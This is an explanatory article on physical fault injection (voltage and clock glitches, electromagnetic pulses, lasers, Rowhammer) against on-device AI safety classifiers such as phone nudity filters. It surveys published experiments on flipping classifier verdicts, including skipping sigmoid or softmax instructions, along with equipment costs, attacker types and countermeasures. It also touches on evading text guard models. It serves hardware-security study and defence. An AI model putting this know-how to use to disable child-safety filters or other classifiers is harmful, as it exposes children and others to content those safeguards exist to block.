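# Physical fault injection against on-device AI safety classifiers and model weights

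## Safety classifiers on devices and the people who can reach the hardware

An on-device safety classifier is a machine-learning model that runs on the user's own device and classifies content or situations as harmful or harmless, so that the device can block, blur or flag the harmful ones. For example, a phone can use one to blur a nude photo before a child sees it, and cameras and drones can run similar models to detect hazards. Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a chip so that it computes or stores a wrong value, for example with a brief drop in its supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. A firm can restrict physical access to the chips in its data centre, but a customer who owns a phone has physical access to the chip that runs its classifier.

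On Android phones, the blurring relies on SafetyCore, a system service for Android 9 and later. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, the service runs only when an app requests a classification, processes the content on the phone, and sends neither the content nor the result to Google's servers. Google Messages is one of the apps that use it. If an incoming picture may contain nudity, Messages blurs it and shows a warning, which the user can tap through. The feature is off by default for adults and on for teenagers. Supervised children cannot turn it off, but their parents can. Google's help page for these warnings acknowledges that the detection can miss nudity and can flag pictures that contain none, so a single nude photo that gets through is not evidence that someone tampered with the chip.

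Apple's counterpart on children's devices is Communication Safety, which also analyses pictures on the device and is on by default for users under 18 with a Child Account. It covers Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime, shared albums and the picture pickers of some third-party apps. If a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 needs it to unblur a picture. Since 14 September 2026 the feature has also detected gore and violence, as Help Net Security reported in *Apple parental controls in iOS 27 let kids ask before opening new websites* (2026). According to that article, this detection includes live FaceTime calls, but Apple's support page limits it to FaceTime video messages.

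### The British plan to make blocking compulsory

Both products mostly warn and blur, but the British government wants them to block nude images. In June 2026 it gave Apple and Google three months to act or face legislation. The Home Office objected in *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* that Apple's nudity detection did not cover the camera, search or third-party messaging services. It asked for blocking across the whole device, on phones already in use as well as new ones.

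The companies made partial commitments. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* on 8 September, the culture secretary told Parliament that these did not match the scale of the problem. She promised primary legislation "as soon as we can", but left room to reconsider if the companies met the goal first. The UK government published its principles a day later in *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*. Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image through any feature or app on the device. The filter must be on from the start, and users should be able to get past it only through a robust check that they are adults.

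News since September has added little detail. On 10 November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) wrote in *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* that the content of the legislation remained to be seen and that its technical feasibility was complex. At about the same time, a government spokesperson quoted in LBC's *Block child sex abuse images on all devices sold in Britain* still described the law as in preparation. Press coverage up to early December mentions no bill before Parliament. Campaigners want a broader measure that would make every device sold in Britain, including adults' phones, block child sexual abuse material. Nandy said the government was "actively looking at" this, according to LBC's *Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones*.

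An adult exemption also puts a second decision, whether the user is an adult, on the phone. Apple already estimates age from a selfie in some countries, including Britain, and may ask for proof of age when a user changes certain safety settings. Biometric Update's *Apple adds facial age estimation to iOS as age assurance laws spread* describes models that run partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers, and the phone combines the results. Users who pass do not have to repeat the check. If turning off a filter depended on this check, a single wrong "adult" result could disable the filter permanently, even if the nudity classifier still worked correctly.

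### One picture, from memory to screen

A classifier's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Each one sets how strongly one value inside the model influences another. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes for a particular picture, so they change with every picture while the weights stay the same. The phone holds both as bits (zeros and ones). To save space and time, developers often store the weights in short formats such as INT8, which uses eight bits to represent each weight as a whole number from -128 to 127.

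*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of AI on phones, divides a phone's AI system into input handling, the stored model file, the runtime software that carries out the computation, and the surrounding hardware environment. Processing a photo that arrives in a messaging app involves all four.

The model's weights are on the phone before there is a photo to check. They are stored in flash, which keeps its contents without power, and the runtime copies them into DRAM, the phone's working memory, when it loads the model. A wrong bit in flash is copied into DRAM at every load, while one that arises in DRAM affects every picture the phone checks until the model is reloaded.

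Before running a safety classifier, an app may check whether it is enabled. In Apple's guide for app developers, *Detecting sensitive content in media and providing intervention options*, the app first reads a policy value that reflects the user's settings. If the value is "disabled", the sample code stops and doesn't check the content. A value wrongly read as "disabled" therefore keeps the classifier from running. Apps also need a permission from Apple, and without it the framework never returns a positive result.

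Next, software decodes the photo, shrinks it to the size the model expects and rescales the pixel values. The model classifies this copy rather than the original that the user sees. One corrupted pixel would seldom change the result, but a wrong image size, or a wrong address that points to a blank region of memory, would make the model classify something other than the photo.

The model then does most of its arithmetic, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming activations by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums to produce the next layer's activations. For one unit in a layer, with incoming activations a₁ to aₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the output is f(w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b). A fault can corrupt any of these numbers, the running total or the order of the steps. The work is also spread across different parts of the chip. *MobileGrail*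 (2026) describes a safety model for AI agents that operate a phone, with its language-model weights cut to eight or four bits. On a current phone processor, this model runs mainly on the neural accelerator, while the ordinary processor runs the operations that the accelerator does not support. A disturbance confined to one part of the chip would therefore affect only some of the steps.

The last layer produces a score, and the phone blurs the picture if that score is at or above a threshold. An error earlier in the computation removes the blur only if it brings the score below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a picture that scores 0.97 stays blurred unless the error lowers its score by more than 0.47, but for one that scores 0.55, any drop of more than 0.05 is enough. Smaller errors can therefore change the result for pictures that score close to the threshold, whether above or below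 it. The threshold is also a stored number, and a wrong value would change the cutoff for every picture.

After the model's score is compared with the threshold, no margin remains to absorb an error. Apple's framework gives the app only a yes-or-no value called isSensitive, and a branch in the sample code displays the picture if the value is false. This doesn't establish that one flipped bit would unblur a picture on an iPhone, because the sample is advice to outside developers, Apple may have built Messages differently, and a yes-or-no value in source code can take several forms by the time it reaches the processor. It does show that the decision depends on a few values other than the weights and activations that much of the research on faults in neural networks concerns.

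Some designs put part of this chain inside a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that the rest of the phone's software cannot read or change. Huang and colleagues describe this isolation as a safeguard against compromise by software. It does not by itself protect against a physical attack, because a pulse can disturb the silicon without going through software.

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is something that goes wrong in the chip, such as a flipped bit in a weight. An error is a wrong value that results in the computation, such as a score of 0.90 instead of 0.93. A failure is wrong behaviour that somebody outside could observe, such as a nude photo on a child's screen. If the phone blurs pictures that score above 0.5, a score of 0.90 still leads to a blur, so there is a fault and an error but no failure. If the score had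 dropped to 0.40, the phone would have shown the picture without a crash or a message. Engineers call this kind of wrong result silent data corruption. A failure can also be a false positive, such as when the phone blurs a holiday photo. That is a nuisance on a phone, but making a drone stop for a nonexistent hazard could be the whole aim of an attack.

### Classifiers, guard models and refusals

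Chatbots also have two kinds of safety filter, which fail differently. One is a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the user's prompt, the chatbot's reply or both. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several, including Llama Guard, which Meta built from a language model with seven billion weights. Newer guards can be far smaller. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one that is competitive with guards 23 to 90 times its size. It checks a text for several things in one pass, such as the type of harm and signs of an attempt to trick the chatbot, and fixed rules then combine the results into a verdict. This guard seems exposed to faults in much the same way as the nudity filter, because in both a model produces values and a small piece of ordinary code turns them into a decision.

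The other form is refusal. Developers train a language model to decline harmful requests, and that training changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else. The model writes a refusal as it writes any other text, one token at a time, with no separate score or threshold. *ExpGuard* mentions WildGuard, a separate guard that measures how often the chatbot itself refuses.

A guard model and a chatbot's trained refusals can fail independently. In an example from *LionGuard 2* (2025), Singaporean slang got a chatbot to produce unsafe text despite its safety training. The slang also got past commercial moderation filters, but a small guard built for Singapore caught it. The reverse can presumably happen too. If a fault flips a guard's verdict to "safe", the chatbot behind it can still refuse. An experiment that breaks an image classifier is therefore fair evidence about nudity filters,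 weaker evidence about text guards, and very little evidence about trained refusals.

### Who can reach the chip

In their survey, Huang and colleagues sort attackers by whether they control the input, the model file or the running software. Their table of known attacks has no entry for physical faults. The closest entry is tampering with the weights in the stored file, which can produce the same wrong values as a fault would. For physical attacks, it is more useful to sort people by how long they have the device and whether anyone is watching. The motives below are inferred from how the products work, not from recorded attacks.

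The owner, or whoever carries the phone every day, has unlimited time and privacy to attack it, but often has no reason to. Adults and unsupervised teenagers can switch off Google's warnings themselves. A motive appears only where someone else controls the setting, as with a supervised child or an under-13 who lacks the passcode. Even then, there are simpler ways around the protections. Help Net Security pointed out that a child who uses a hand-me-down phone under someone else's Apple account gets none of Apple's age-based protections. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) describes a software attack that defeated SafetyCore's protection.

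The British proposals would change which owners have a motive to defeat the classifier. Under the September principles, these are minors and adults who cannot or will not prove their age. If the government went on to require every phone to block child sexual abuse material, they would be adult offenders, who could not lift the block by proving their age. Such offenders may have money, technical help and spare phones to ruin while practising, which a twelve-year-old rarely has. The same classifier would need much stronger protection against them, so a designer should establish which case applies before choosing protections.

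A stranger with brief access to someone else's phone gains little from a fault that lasts for only one computation, because the picture that matters will probably arrive later. This attacker needs a change that persists, and the obvious concern is an adult who wants to disable a child's filter. A temporary fault can be enough against a security camera or a parked drone, because the stranger may be standing in front of the lens and need only one missed detection at the right moment.

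Someone in the supply chain, such as a factory worker, a repairer or a reseller, can open the device before the user sees it, and may handle hundreds of devices. If blocking became compulsory, some people might buy phones whose filter secretly did nothing. A repairer could also sabotage one customer's device. The Home Office said in June that the law might apply to retailers as well as the makers of operating systems. This attacker also has to make a lasting change, and a software update that replaces the model could undo it. Google publishes transparency logs for the SafetyCore package, which help outsiders check the software it ships. The logs don't show what a particular chip computes with that software after a stranger has opened the case.

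## How voltage drops, electromagnetic pulses and lasers cause faults

A chip represents each bit as a voltage, high for 1 and low for 0, and computes by passing these voltages through transistors, which work as electrical switches. A drop in the supply voltage makes the signals arrive late. A laser turns on transistors that should be off. An electromagnetic pulse disturbs the supply without touching the chip, but researchers still disagree about how this disturbance leads to faults.

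### Voltage and clock glitches

Nearly all digital chips work in steps set by a clock, a signal that rises and falls at a regular rate. Small storage cells called flip-flops hold the bits between steps. When the clock rises, one group of flip-flops releases its bits into a block of logic, such as an adder, and the result has to reach the next group before the clock rises again. The chip computes correctly as long as

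T ≥ t_cq + t_logic + t_setup

Here T is the clock period, the time from one rising edge to the next. The delay t_cq is the time a flip-flop takes after the edge to output its stored bit, t_logic is the time the signal takes along the slowest path through the logic, and t_setup is how long the result must be stable at the next flip-flop before the next edge arrives. *Power supply glitch induced faults on FPGA* (Zussa, Dutertre and colleagues, 2013) also includes a small correction for skew, which arises when the clock edge reaches the sending and receiving flip-flops at different times.

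Suppose the clock period is 10 nanoseconds and the three delays add up to 8 nanoseconds. If a voltage drop slows this path by 30%, it takes 8 × 1.3 = 10.4 nanoseconds. The clock edge comes 0.4 nanoseconds before the result is ready, and the flip-flop captures a wrong value. A 6-nanosecond path on the same chip would take 7.8 nanoseconds and still deliver the right bit, so a moderate glitch corrupts only the slowest paths. A clock glitch breaks the same condition by shortening T. If one period shrinks to 7 nanoseconds, the 8-nanosecond path fails at normal voltage.

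Logic slows down at low voltage because the transistors pass less current and take longer to charge the next gate. For an inverter, the simplest gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, Zussa and colleagues use a textbook formula for the delay of a rising output:

t = k × [2V_t / (V − V_t) + ln(3 − 4V_t / V)] / (V − V_t)

V is the supply voltage, V_t is the threshold voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct, and k combines properties such as the transistor's dimensions. Because V − V_t appears in two denominators, the delay grows steeply as the supply approaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4 volts, for example, lowering the supply by 12%, from 1.2 to about 1.06 volts, slows the inverter by roughly 30%, which would be enough to cause the fault in the example above.

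Engineers had long assumed that voltage glitches cause faults in this way. Zussa and colleagues tested the assumption on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, while it ran AES encryption. For the same data, they compared the first error caused by a clock glitch with the first caused by a voltage glitch. Across 140 encryption steps, 70% of the voltage faults were identical to the clock faults. Another 10% came from a path slightly faster than the slowest one, and the remaining 20% hit a neighbouring step. This is good evidence for a shared mechanism on that chip, though the researchers explained the 30% that did not match only after seeing the results.

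Which path is slowest depends on the data, so a glitch that corrupts one computation can leave another intact. The same glitch can also give different results on the same data. If a signal changes very close to the clock edge, the flip-flop may enter metastability, where it hovers between 0 and 1 before settling on either. *SoK: A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this state to a ball on top of a hill. A stronger disturbance makes the error predictable because the signal is clearly late.

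Voltage glitches are hard to confine to one part of a chip because a single supply line feeds a large area. Some chips have separate supplies for different cores or memories, so an attacker can disturb one without affecting the others (Boone and Khan, 2021, *An Introduction to Fault Injection (Part 1/3)*). Capacitors on the circuit board smooth out sudden changes in voltage, so attackers usually remove some. Even then, the chip's own supply wiring can spread the drop over time. In early attempts by Zussa and colleagues, one glitch often corrupted two or three successive steps. The glitch must also fall within a narrow range of strength to be useful, since one that is too weak does nothing and one that is too strong resets the chip.

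A sudden rise in voltage is less certain to cause a fault. Liu and colleagues explain that it can make the supply oscillate and briefly fall below its normal level, but Zussa and colleagues could not cause any faults this way on their board. Clock glitches often cannot be used on a chip that generates its own clock, as Synacktiv's *How to voltage fault injection* explains. According to Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman (2020), in *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software*, overheating a chip or running it at a constantly low voltage breaks the same timing condition. Neither method lets the attacker choose when the fault occurs.

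### Electromagnetic pulses

In EMFI, a generator sends a short burst of current through a small coil near the chip. The current creates a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in any closed loop of wire it passes through. By Faraday's law, this voltage equals the rate at which the magnetic flux through the loop changes, so a fast pulse can have a large effect even though the loops are tiny.

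The power and ground wires form a mesh with many closed loops, unlike the wires that carry signals between gates. *Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (Dumont, Lisart and Maurine, 2019) therefore models the pulse as acting mainly on the supply. In this model, the pulse briefly reduces the voltage between power and ground near the coil, much like a voltage glitch confined to one part of the chip.

This drop could produce a wrong bit by slowing the logic enough to break the timing condition. It could also disturb a flip-flop at the moment of capture, so that the flip-flop stores a wrong value even though the right one arrived in time. Researchers call this a sampling fault. Dumont, Lisart and Maurine produced sampling faults in simulation and on a real chip when the pulse coincided with a clock edge. *Highlighting Two EM Fault Models While Analyzing a Digital Sensor Limitations* (Nabhan et al.,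 2023) reports evidence of both mechanisms on one FPGA. The faults looked like sampling faults at moderate clock speeds and like timing faults close to the chip's maximum speed.

In *On the Effect of Clock Frequency on Voltage and Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (2023), Koffas and Vadnala saw timing faults as well as bits that were set to 0, set to 1 or flipped. They argue that a third model, based on electric charge, fits their results better than the sampling model. These findings may all be correct for the chips and speeds tested. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) conclude that the detailed mechanism is not fully understood for any commercial target. This matters for defence because a sensor designed for one mechanism can miss faults caused by another.

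The package can often stay closed because a magnetic field passes through plastic. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024) ranks EMFI as the least invasive of the four hardware methods it covers, because the method doesn't require touching the chip or removing parts from the board. The coil still has to be close. Kučerák and colleagues took the casing off a USB stick that runs neural networks, but left the chip inside its package. The field also spreads out, so the pulse reaches more than one small circuit. One of their coils was about half as wide as the silicon and disturbed a substantial part of the chip at once.

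### Lasers

A photon, or particle of light, with enough energy frees an electron in silicon and leaves behind a positively charged gap called a hole. Most of these pairs would recombine, but a switched-off transistor contains junctions with a strong electric field that pulls the electron and hole in opposite directions, creating a current. With enough light, the transistor conducts when it should block current. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, describes how the current created by the light disturbs logic and stored bits.

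Laser light can change a stored bit until something overwrites it. SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, keeps each bit in a pair of inverters connected in a ring, so that each inverter's output holds the other's steady. If light makes one transistor conduct for a moment, the output of its inverter changes, the other inverter follows, and the cell keeps its new value after the light has gone.

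In *Optical Fault Induction Attacks*, Skorobogatov and Anderson (2002) used light from a second-hand $30 camera flash to cause faults. They mounted the flash on a microscope and focused the light on the memory of a common microcontroller, a small processor used in appliances. They could set any single bit to 0 or 1, depending on which part of its memory cell they lit.

Attackers usually have to open the chip because its package is opaque. Layers of metal wiring also cover many of the transistors on the front of the silicon, so attackers often work from the back, using infrared light that passes through the silicon but still creates charge near the transistors. Skorobogatov and Anderson called such attacks "semi-invasive" because they expose the silicon without cutting into it or making electrical contact. The preparation can still ruin the device, and it was destructive in Plin's experiment.

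Plin attacked a microcontroller whose debug access, which lets engineers inspect and control a running processor, had been permanently disabled. Laser pulses at two spots less than two micrometres apart set two control bits that restored this access until a full reset. Other pulses cleared bits over a much wider area and often cleared the whole register, a small store for values in current use, so a precisely aimed laser does not always change exactly one bit. Excess energy can also cause latch-up, a self-sustaining short circuit that can leave the chip unresponsive or destroy it.

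The evidence for single-bit control comes largely from chips with fairly large transistors. Liu and colleagues cite successful tests on a 350-nanometre chip in 2010 and a 45-nanometre chip in 2016, although the 2016 test had limitations. The transistors in current phone processors are much smaller, so a laser spot of the same size covers more of them.

### Fault models

People who write or protect software need to know what the disturbance does to the program more than how it travels through the silicon, and a fault model describes that effect. At the level of single bits, a set fault changes a bit to 1, a reset fault changes it to 0, and a flip inverts it. A set fault has no effect on a bit that is already 1, so an attacker who can only set bits cannot produce every wrong value.

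A fault can also change how a processor executes instructions. Boone and Khan list skipped instructions, wrong data read from memory, wrongly decoded instructions and results that are never written to their register. They consider it fairly easy to skip one instruction but harder to skip several nearby ones. It is also easier to turn a value into all zeros or all ones than into a particular value the attacker chooses. If the disturbance is too strong, the processor crashes or hangs. A crash in a filter that blurs pictures might block the picture or let it through, depending on how the rest of the software responds.

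Suppose a phone stores the classifier's verdict in a register, then runs a branch instruction that determines whether the phone blurs or displays the picture. A flipped bit in the register could change the verdict. If the verdict never reached the register, the value from the previous picture might remain there. If the processor skipped the branch, the result would depend on which code came next, so the same fault could display the picture in one version of the program and blur it in another.

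Skipped branches matter mainly on the ordinary processor. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, note that neural accelerators generally follow a fixed sequence of operations without conditional branches. A wrong weight, activation or sum is a more natural fault model for accelerators.

The fault model also determines what a protection can guarantee. Liu and colleagues give the example of a PIN check that originally returned 0 or 1, which differ in one bit. They replaced these with two eight-bit values that differ in every bit, so that no single flip can turn "wrong" into "right". But a fault that skips a branch instruction could bypass the test of that value, however many bits it has. A fault model can also be too broad to be useful. Liu and colleagues report that tools which assume almost any bit can flip mark nearly every line of a program as vulnerable,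 which gives a programmer little help in deciding what to protect.

### Transient and persistent faults

A transient fault affects a computation in progress without changing any stored value. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021), for example, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues aimed a laser at a microcontroller's flash memory while the processor was reading from it. The laser made chosen bits read as 1 instead of 0, but the data in the flash remained correct, so the next undisturbed read would return the right value. This method could not make a 1 read as 0.

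A persistent fault changes stored data and lasts until that data is rewritten or reloaded. When Kučerák and colleagues sent single pulses at their AI accelerator, some made it misclassify pictures repeatedly until they reloaded the model. This also happened when the device was idle with a model already loaded, so an attacker who wants this kind of fault does not have to send the pulse during a classification. The chip offers no way to read its internal memory, so the researchers inferred the corruption from the repeated errors and the recovery after a reload.

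The same disturbance can cause a transient fault in one memory and a persistent fault in another. If a pulse corrupts a weight while a phone is copying it from flash to DRAM, the copy in flash stays correct but the DRAM holds the wrong weight. Reloading the weight from flash corrects this error, but it can't repair physical damage.

### Precision, access and cost

The methods differ most in how small an area they can disturb. In lecture slides, Dutertre (2018) rated control over location as low for clock and voltage glitches, average for electromagnetic pulses and very good for lasers. The table compares them more broadly.

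| Method | Precision in space | Precision in time | Access needed | Equipment class | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | Low: everything that uses the same clock | Very high: a single clock cycle | Connection to an external clock line | Hobbyist electronics | Crash or reset |
| Voltage glitch | Low: everything on the same supply | High, but the supply wiring can smear the drop | Connection to the supply, usually with capacitors removed | Hobbyist electronics | Reset, errors in neighbouring steps |
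| EMFI | Medium: the area near the coil | High | Coil close to the chip, package often closed | Specialist pulse generator, with cheap homemade versions | Hang, several errors at once |
| Laser | Very high: one bit on some chips | Very high | Opened package and exposed silicon | Laboratory bench, with crude cheap versions | Latch-up, damage to the chip |

Liu and colleagues estimate that equipment costs $50 to $600 for clock and voltage glitches, $4,000 to over $10,000 for EMFI, and $500 to over $50,000 for lasers. Plin's setup cost about $250,000. The price also depends on the fault the attacker needs. Liu and colleagues reproduce figures from an earlier survey in which the electromagnetic equipment to skip an instruction on a simple microcontroller cost $10, while setting or resetting bits on the same type of chip cost about $30,000.

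Liu and colleagues also list success rates of 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, about 2% for EMFI and about 100% for lasers. These figures come from separate studies with different targets, so they are a poor basis for ranking the methods. The average time to success is more informative. An attacker with a 1% success rate and ten attempts a minute needs about ten minutes on average, while one with a 0.1% rate and a thousand attempts a minute needs about one minute. Even a low rate might be enough for a phone's owner, who can keep trying, but the rate matters far more to a stranger who has only one attempt at a security camera.

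### Rowhammer and radiation

Rowhammer flips memory bits using only software. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge and has to refresh it regularly. If a program repeatedly reads one row of memory, cells in neighbouring rows can leak charge faster and lose their value before the next refresh. Researchers first described the effect in 2014, causing bit flips with as few as 139,000 reads, and demonstrated an attack on Android devices in 2016. The attacker has to run code on the device and get the target data into vulnerable cells, but does not have to open the case.

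Some other software attacks misuse a processor's power-management controls to create voltage or clock faults. Boone and Khan give CLKSCREW and Plundervolt as examples. The difference between software and physical attacks matters when reading research on AI models. Two well-known studies discussed in *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) simulated bit flips in neural-network weights, assuming Rowhammer had caused them. These results do not establish that someone with a coil or a laser could flip the same bits.

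Radiation can produce similar errors, but nobody chooses where or when it strikes. A 1975 paper reported four such upsets in 17 years of satellite operation. Liu and colleagues also mention an election computer that counted 4,096 extra votes, which they attribute to a cosmic ray. A single flipped bit in the vote counter would explain that number, since 4,096 is 2¹².

Radiation engineers call a brief false signal a single-event transient, a changed stored bit a single-event upset, and a loss of function, such as a hang, a single-event functional interrupt. Kučerák and colleagues use these terms for the effects of their pulses because the outcomes look alike. They warn that their results do not predict how often radiation would cause errors in normal use. Likewise, a low rate of random upsets is weak evidence that a device can resist an attacker, who can choose where and when to cause a fault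 and try again after a failure.

### Origins in attacks on cryptographic chips

Engineers had used lasers to simulate the effects of radiation on electronics since the 1960s, but security research on deliberate faults began with smartcards and other chips that hold secret keys. In 1997, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed in theory that a faulty digital signature could reveal the key that produced it. Biham and Shamir extended the idea to secret-key encryption the same year. By the time Skorobogatov and Anderson published their work with the camera flash in 2002, many chips already had protection against glitches. Much of the equipment and vocabulary in research on AI models comes from this field. An attacker who wants a key often has to collect faulty outputs and work backwards from them, but one who targets a safety classifier may only need it to give a wrong verdict.

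## Faults while the classifier is running

How much a transient fault affects an image classifier's verdict depends largely on which step of the computation it hits. An error in an early layer often fades before it reaches the verdict, but one in the last few steps has little chance to fade. Experiments on real chips broadly support this, with some important exceptions.

### Why late errors matter more

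Suppose a filter has two classes, harmful and harmless, and its last layer gives a nude photo a raw score of 4.0 for harmful and 0.5 for harmless. (All the scores in this example are invented.) A function called softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. It raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum:

p(harmful) = e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^0.5) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 1.6) = 0.97

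The phone blurs the photo because "harmful" has the higher score, with a lead of 3.5. The photo stays blurred unless an error removes that whole lead.

Suppose a fault changes one of the roughly 100,000 values that the first layer computes for this photo. As Ordoñez and Yang explain in *Derailed* (2024), later steps often mask such an error. The ReLU function, which many models apply after each layer, replaces negative values with zero, and pooling steps reduce a group of neighbouring values to one, such as the largest of four. An error that makes a value smaller may therefore disappear. Say this one survives but reduces the lead by only 0.02, to 3.48. An attacker would need more than 175 such errors, all in the same direction, to unblur the photo. If their directions were random, most would cancel, and 175 errors would typically shift the lead by only about 0.26.

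Near the end of the classifier's computation, a single imprecise error can change the verdict. If the harmful score is 4.0 and the harmless score is 0.5, a fault that changes the harmful score to 0, or to any other value below 0.5, makes the verdict "harmless". The attacker does not have to control the size of the error or know how the earlier layers work. Success still depends partly on luck, because a fault that set the harmless score to 0 instead would only increase the harmful score's lead to 4.0. A fault in the comparison itself, such as a skipped branch, can change the verdict without changing either score.

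The attacker therefore needs less control over which value a late fault changes and by how much, but must time the fault more precisely, because the final comparison takes a few instructions while an early layer can take millions.

### Copying the picture and running the first layers

Before the model runs, the processor copies the picture's pixels to where the first layer will read them. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) disturbed this step on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The pictures came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many of these experiments use because a model for it fits on a small chip. Some electromagnetic pulses set a pixel to 0, and some voltage glitches changed a pixel from 0 to 87. One wrong pixel out of 784 did not affect a normal model's classifications. Some faults corrupted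 several bytes at once, but the researchers did not study their effects.

The first layers of an image classifier are usually convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) attacked a convolutional layer with 32 filters on another Cortex-M4 chip. Their model sorted pictures of clothes into ten types and, when no faults were injected, classified 77% of 100 test pictures correctly. An electromagnetic pulse made the processor skip one instruction and leave the loop over the filters early, so the remaining filters never ran.

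Losing almost half of the filters made little difference, probably because the model had more filters than it needed. But when the processor left the loop at the first filter, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing. A laser had the same effect at that point. Pulses at two other points in the loop also sharply reduced accuracy, but they did so by crashing the board.

When a layer was skipped, the model repeated its answer for the previous picture, because the memory still held that layer's results from that picture. Gaine and colleagues suggest that an identity-checking system could admit a stranger straight after an authorised person. A nudity filter with the same flaw would pass a harmful picture that followed a harmless one and block a harmless picture that followed a harmful one. Clearing the memory between pictures would prevent both errors.

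Early errors usually fade, but skipped instructions are the main exception. A fault that changes one value in the first layer usually does little, while a skipped instruction can cancel thousands of computations. The effect also depends on the software. When Gaine and colleagues simulated a similar fault with CMSIS-NN, ARM's library of fast neural-network routines, the model labelled 98 of 100 pictures as T-shirts.

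They also attacked the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. They corrupted the 24 biases one at a time in a fully connected layer, where every unit receives all the values from the previous layer. For the four biases reported in detail, accuracy fell from 77% to 26–41% with a laser and to 35–56% with EMFI. Results for the others were similar. When they corrupted the first bias, the model labelled about half of the pictures as T-shirts. The researchers conclude that an attacker can easily force a prediction this way, but a label that appears half the time is weak evidence of that. In a simulation, resetting values outside a fixed range restored the original accuracy.

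### The same fault in a hidden layer and at the output

The earliest of these experiments targeted activation functions, the simple functions that a layer applies to its sums. Breier, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepLaser*, aimed a laser at an 8-bit microcontroller on an Arduino board and made it skip single instructions. The faults made ReLU output 0 whatever the input. The sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, returned 1 − y instead of the correct value y, and tanh returned −y instead of y. The researchers could not produce a usable fault in softmax, which returned either nothing or invalid values.

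The network on the chip was tiny and had random weights, so these results did not show what the faults would do to a working classifier. Breier and colleagues estimated this effect by simulating the same faults in the last hidden layer of a model for handwritten digits. To misclassify more than half of the images, an attacker had to hit at least half of the layer's units if they used sigmoid or tanh, and three-quarters if they used ReLU. For a sigmoid layer with 80 units, that means at least 40 successful laser shots during one classification. Gaine and colleagues later attacked ReLU in a complete model on real hardware. Accuracy fell from 77% to 74% with a laser and to 61% with EMFI.

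At the output, a single fault of the same kind was enough. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures*, ran two-class models on a Cortex-M4 chip. These models used a sigmoid to turn one raw score, x, into the final probability:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A clock glitch made the processor skip the instruction that changes the sign of x. The result was

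y′ = 1 / (1 + e^x) = 1 − y

so a probability of 0.97 became 0.03.

A model that told the digit 0 from the digit 1 classified all 1,000 test pictures correctly before the attack and only 12 correctly during it. The accuracy of three larger models that told dogs from cats fell from between 90% and 96% to between 1.1% and 4.4%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the fault reversed the verdicts. The exact share of reversed verdicts is slightly uncertain because the digit model's 988 failures include any pictures for which the board stopped working.

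This is the closest published case to a two-class safety filter. If such a filter blocked pictures scoring 0.5 or more, the fault would reverse nearly every decision. A lower threshold would give some protection. At 0.3, a picture whose score dropped from 0.6 to 0.4 would stay blocked, but one whose score dropped from 0.97 to 0.03 would get through, so the filter would miss the pictures with the highest original scores.

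Lee and colleagues also attacked softmax in models with ten classes. The glitch ended a loop after the first class, which gave that class a probability of 1 and left the others at 0. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 95.88% to 16.09%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos of ten kinds of object, the accuracy of three models fell from around 90% to between 10% and 11%. An attack that worked every time would be expected to leave accuracy at 10%, because every picture would receive the first label and a tenth of the pictures belong in that class.

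In a two-class filter, the effect of this fault would depend on which class the developer had listed first. Every attacked picture would get through if "harmless" came first, and would stay blocked if "harmful" did. Listing "harmful" first would therefore be a simple precaution against this fault, though it would not help against the reversed sigmoid.

An earlier preprint, *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), compared clock and voltage glitches in the same softmax loop. Accuracy on digits fell from 97.74% to 9.77% with clock glitches and to 12.51% with voltage glitches. The voltage glitches crashed the board much more often. A crash lowers the measured accuracy just as a wrong label does, but it does not always let the picture through a filter.

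### Checks on the final scores

Lee and colleagues added checks to both output functions. The protected softmax counts the classes it has processed, computes the exponentials a second time and tests whether the probabilities add up to 1. The protected sigmoid applies the inverse function, log(y / (1 − y)), and tests whether this returns the original raw score. If a test fails, the program stops.

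In 10,000 attacks on the protected softmax, the checks caught 9,256 faults. Another 719 attacks failed, and the model gave the right answer. The model mislabeled the remaining 25 pictures, which the researchers attribute to its ordinary errors. The sigmoid check caught every fault. The checks made each function take almost 90% longer to run, but these functions account for very little of a model's total running time.

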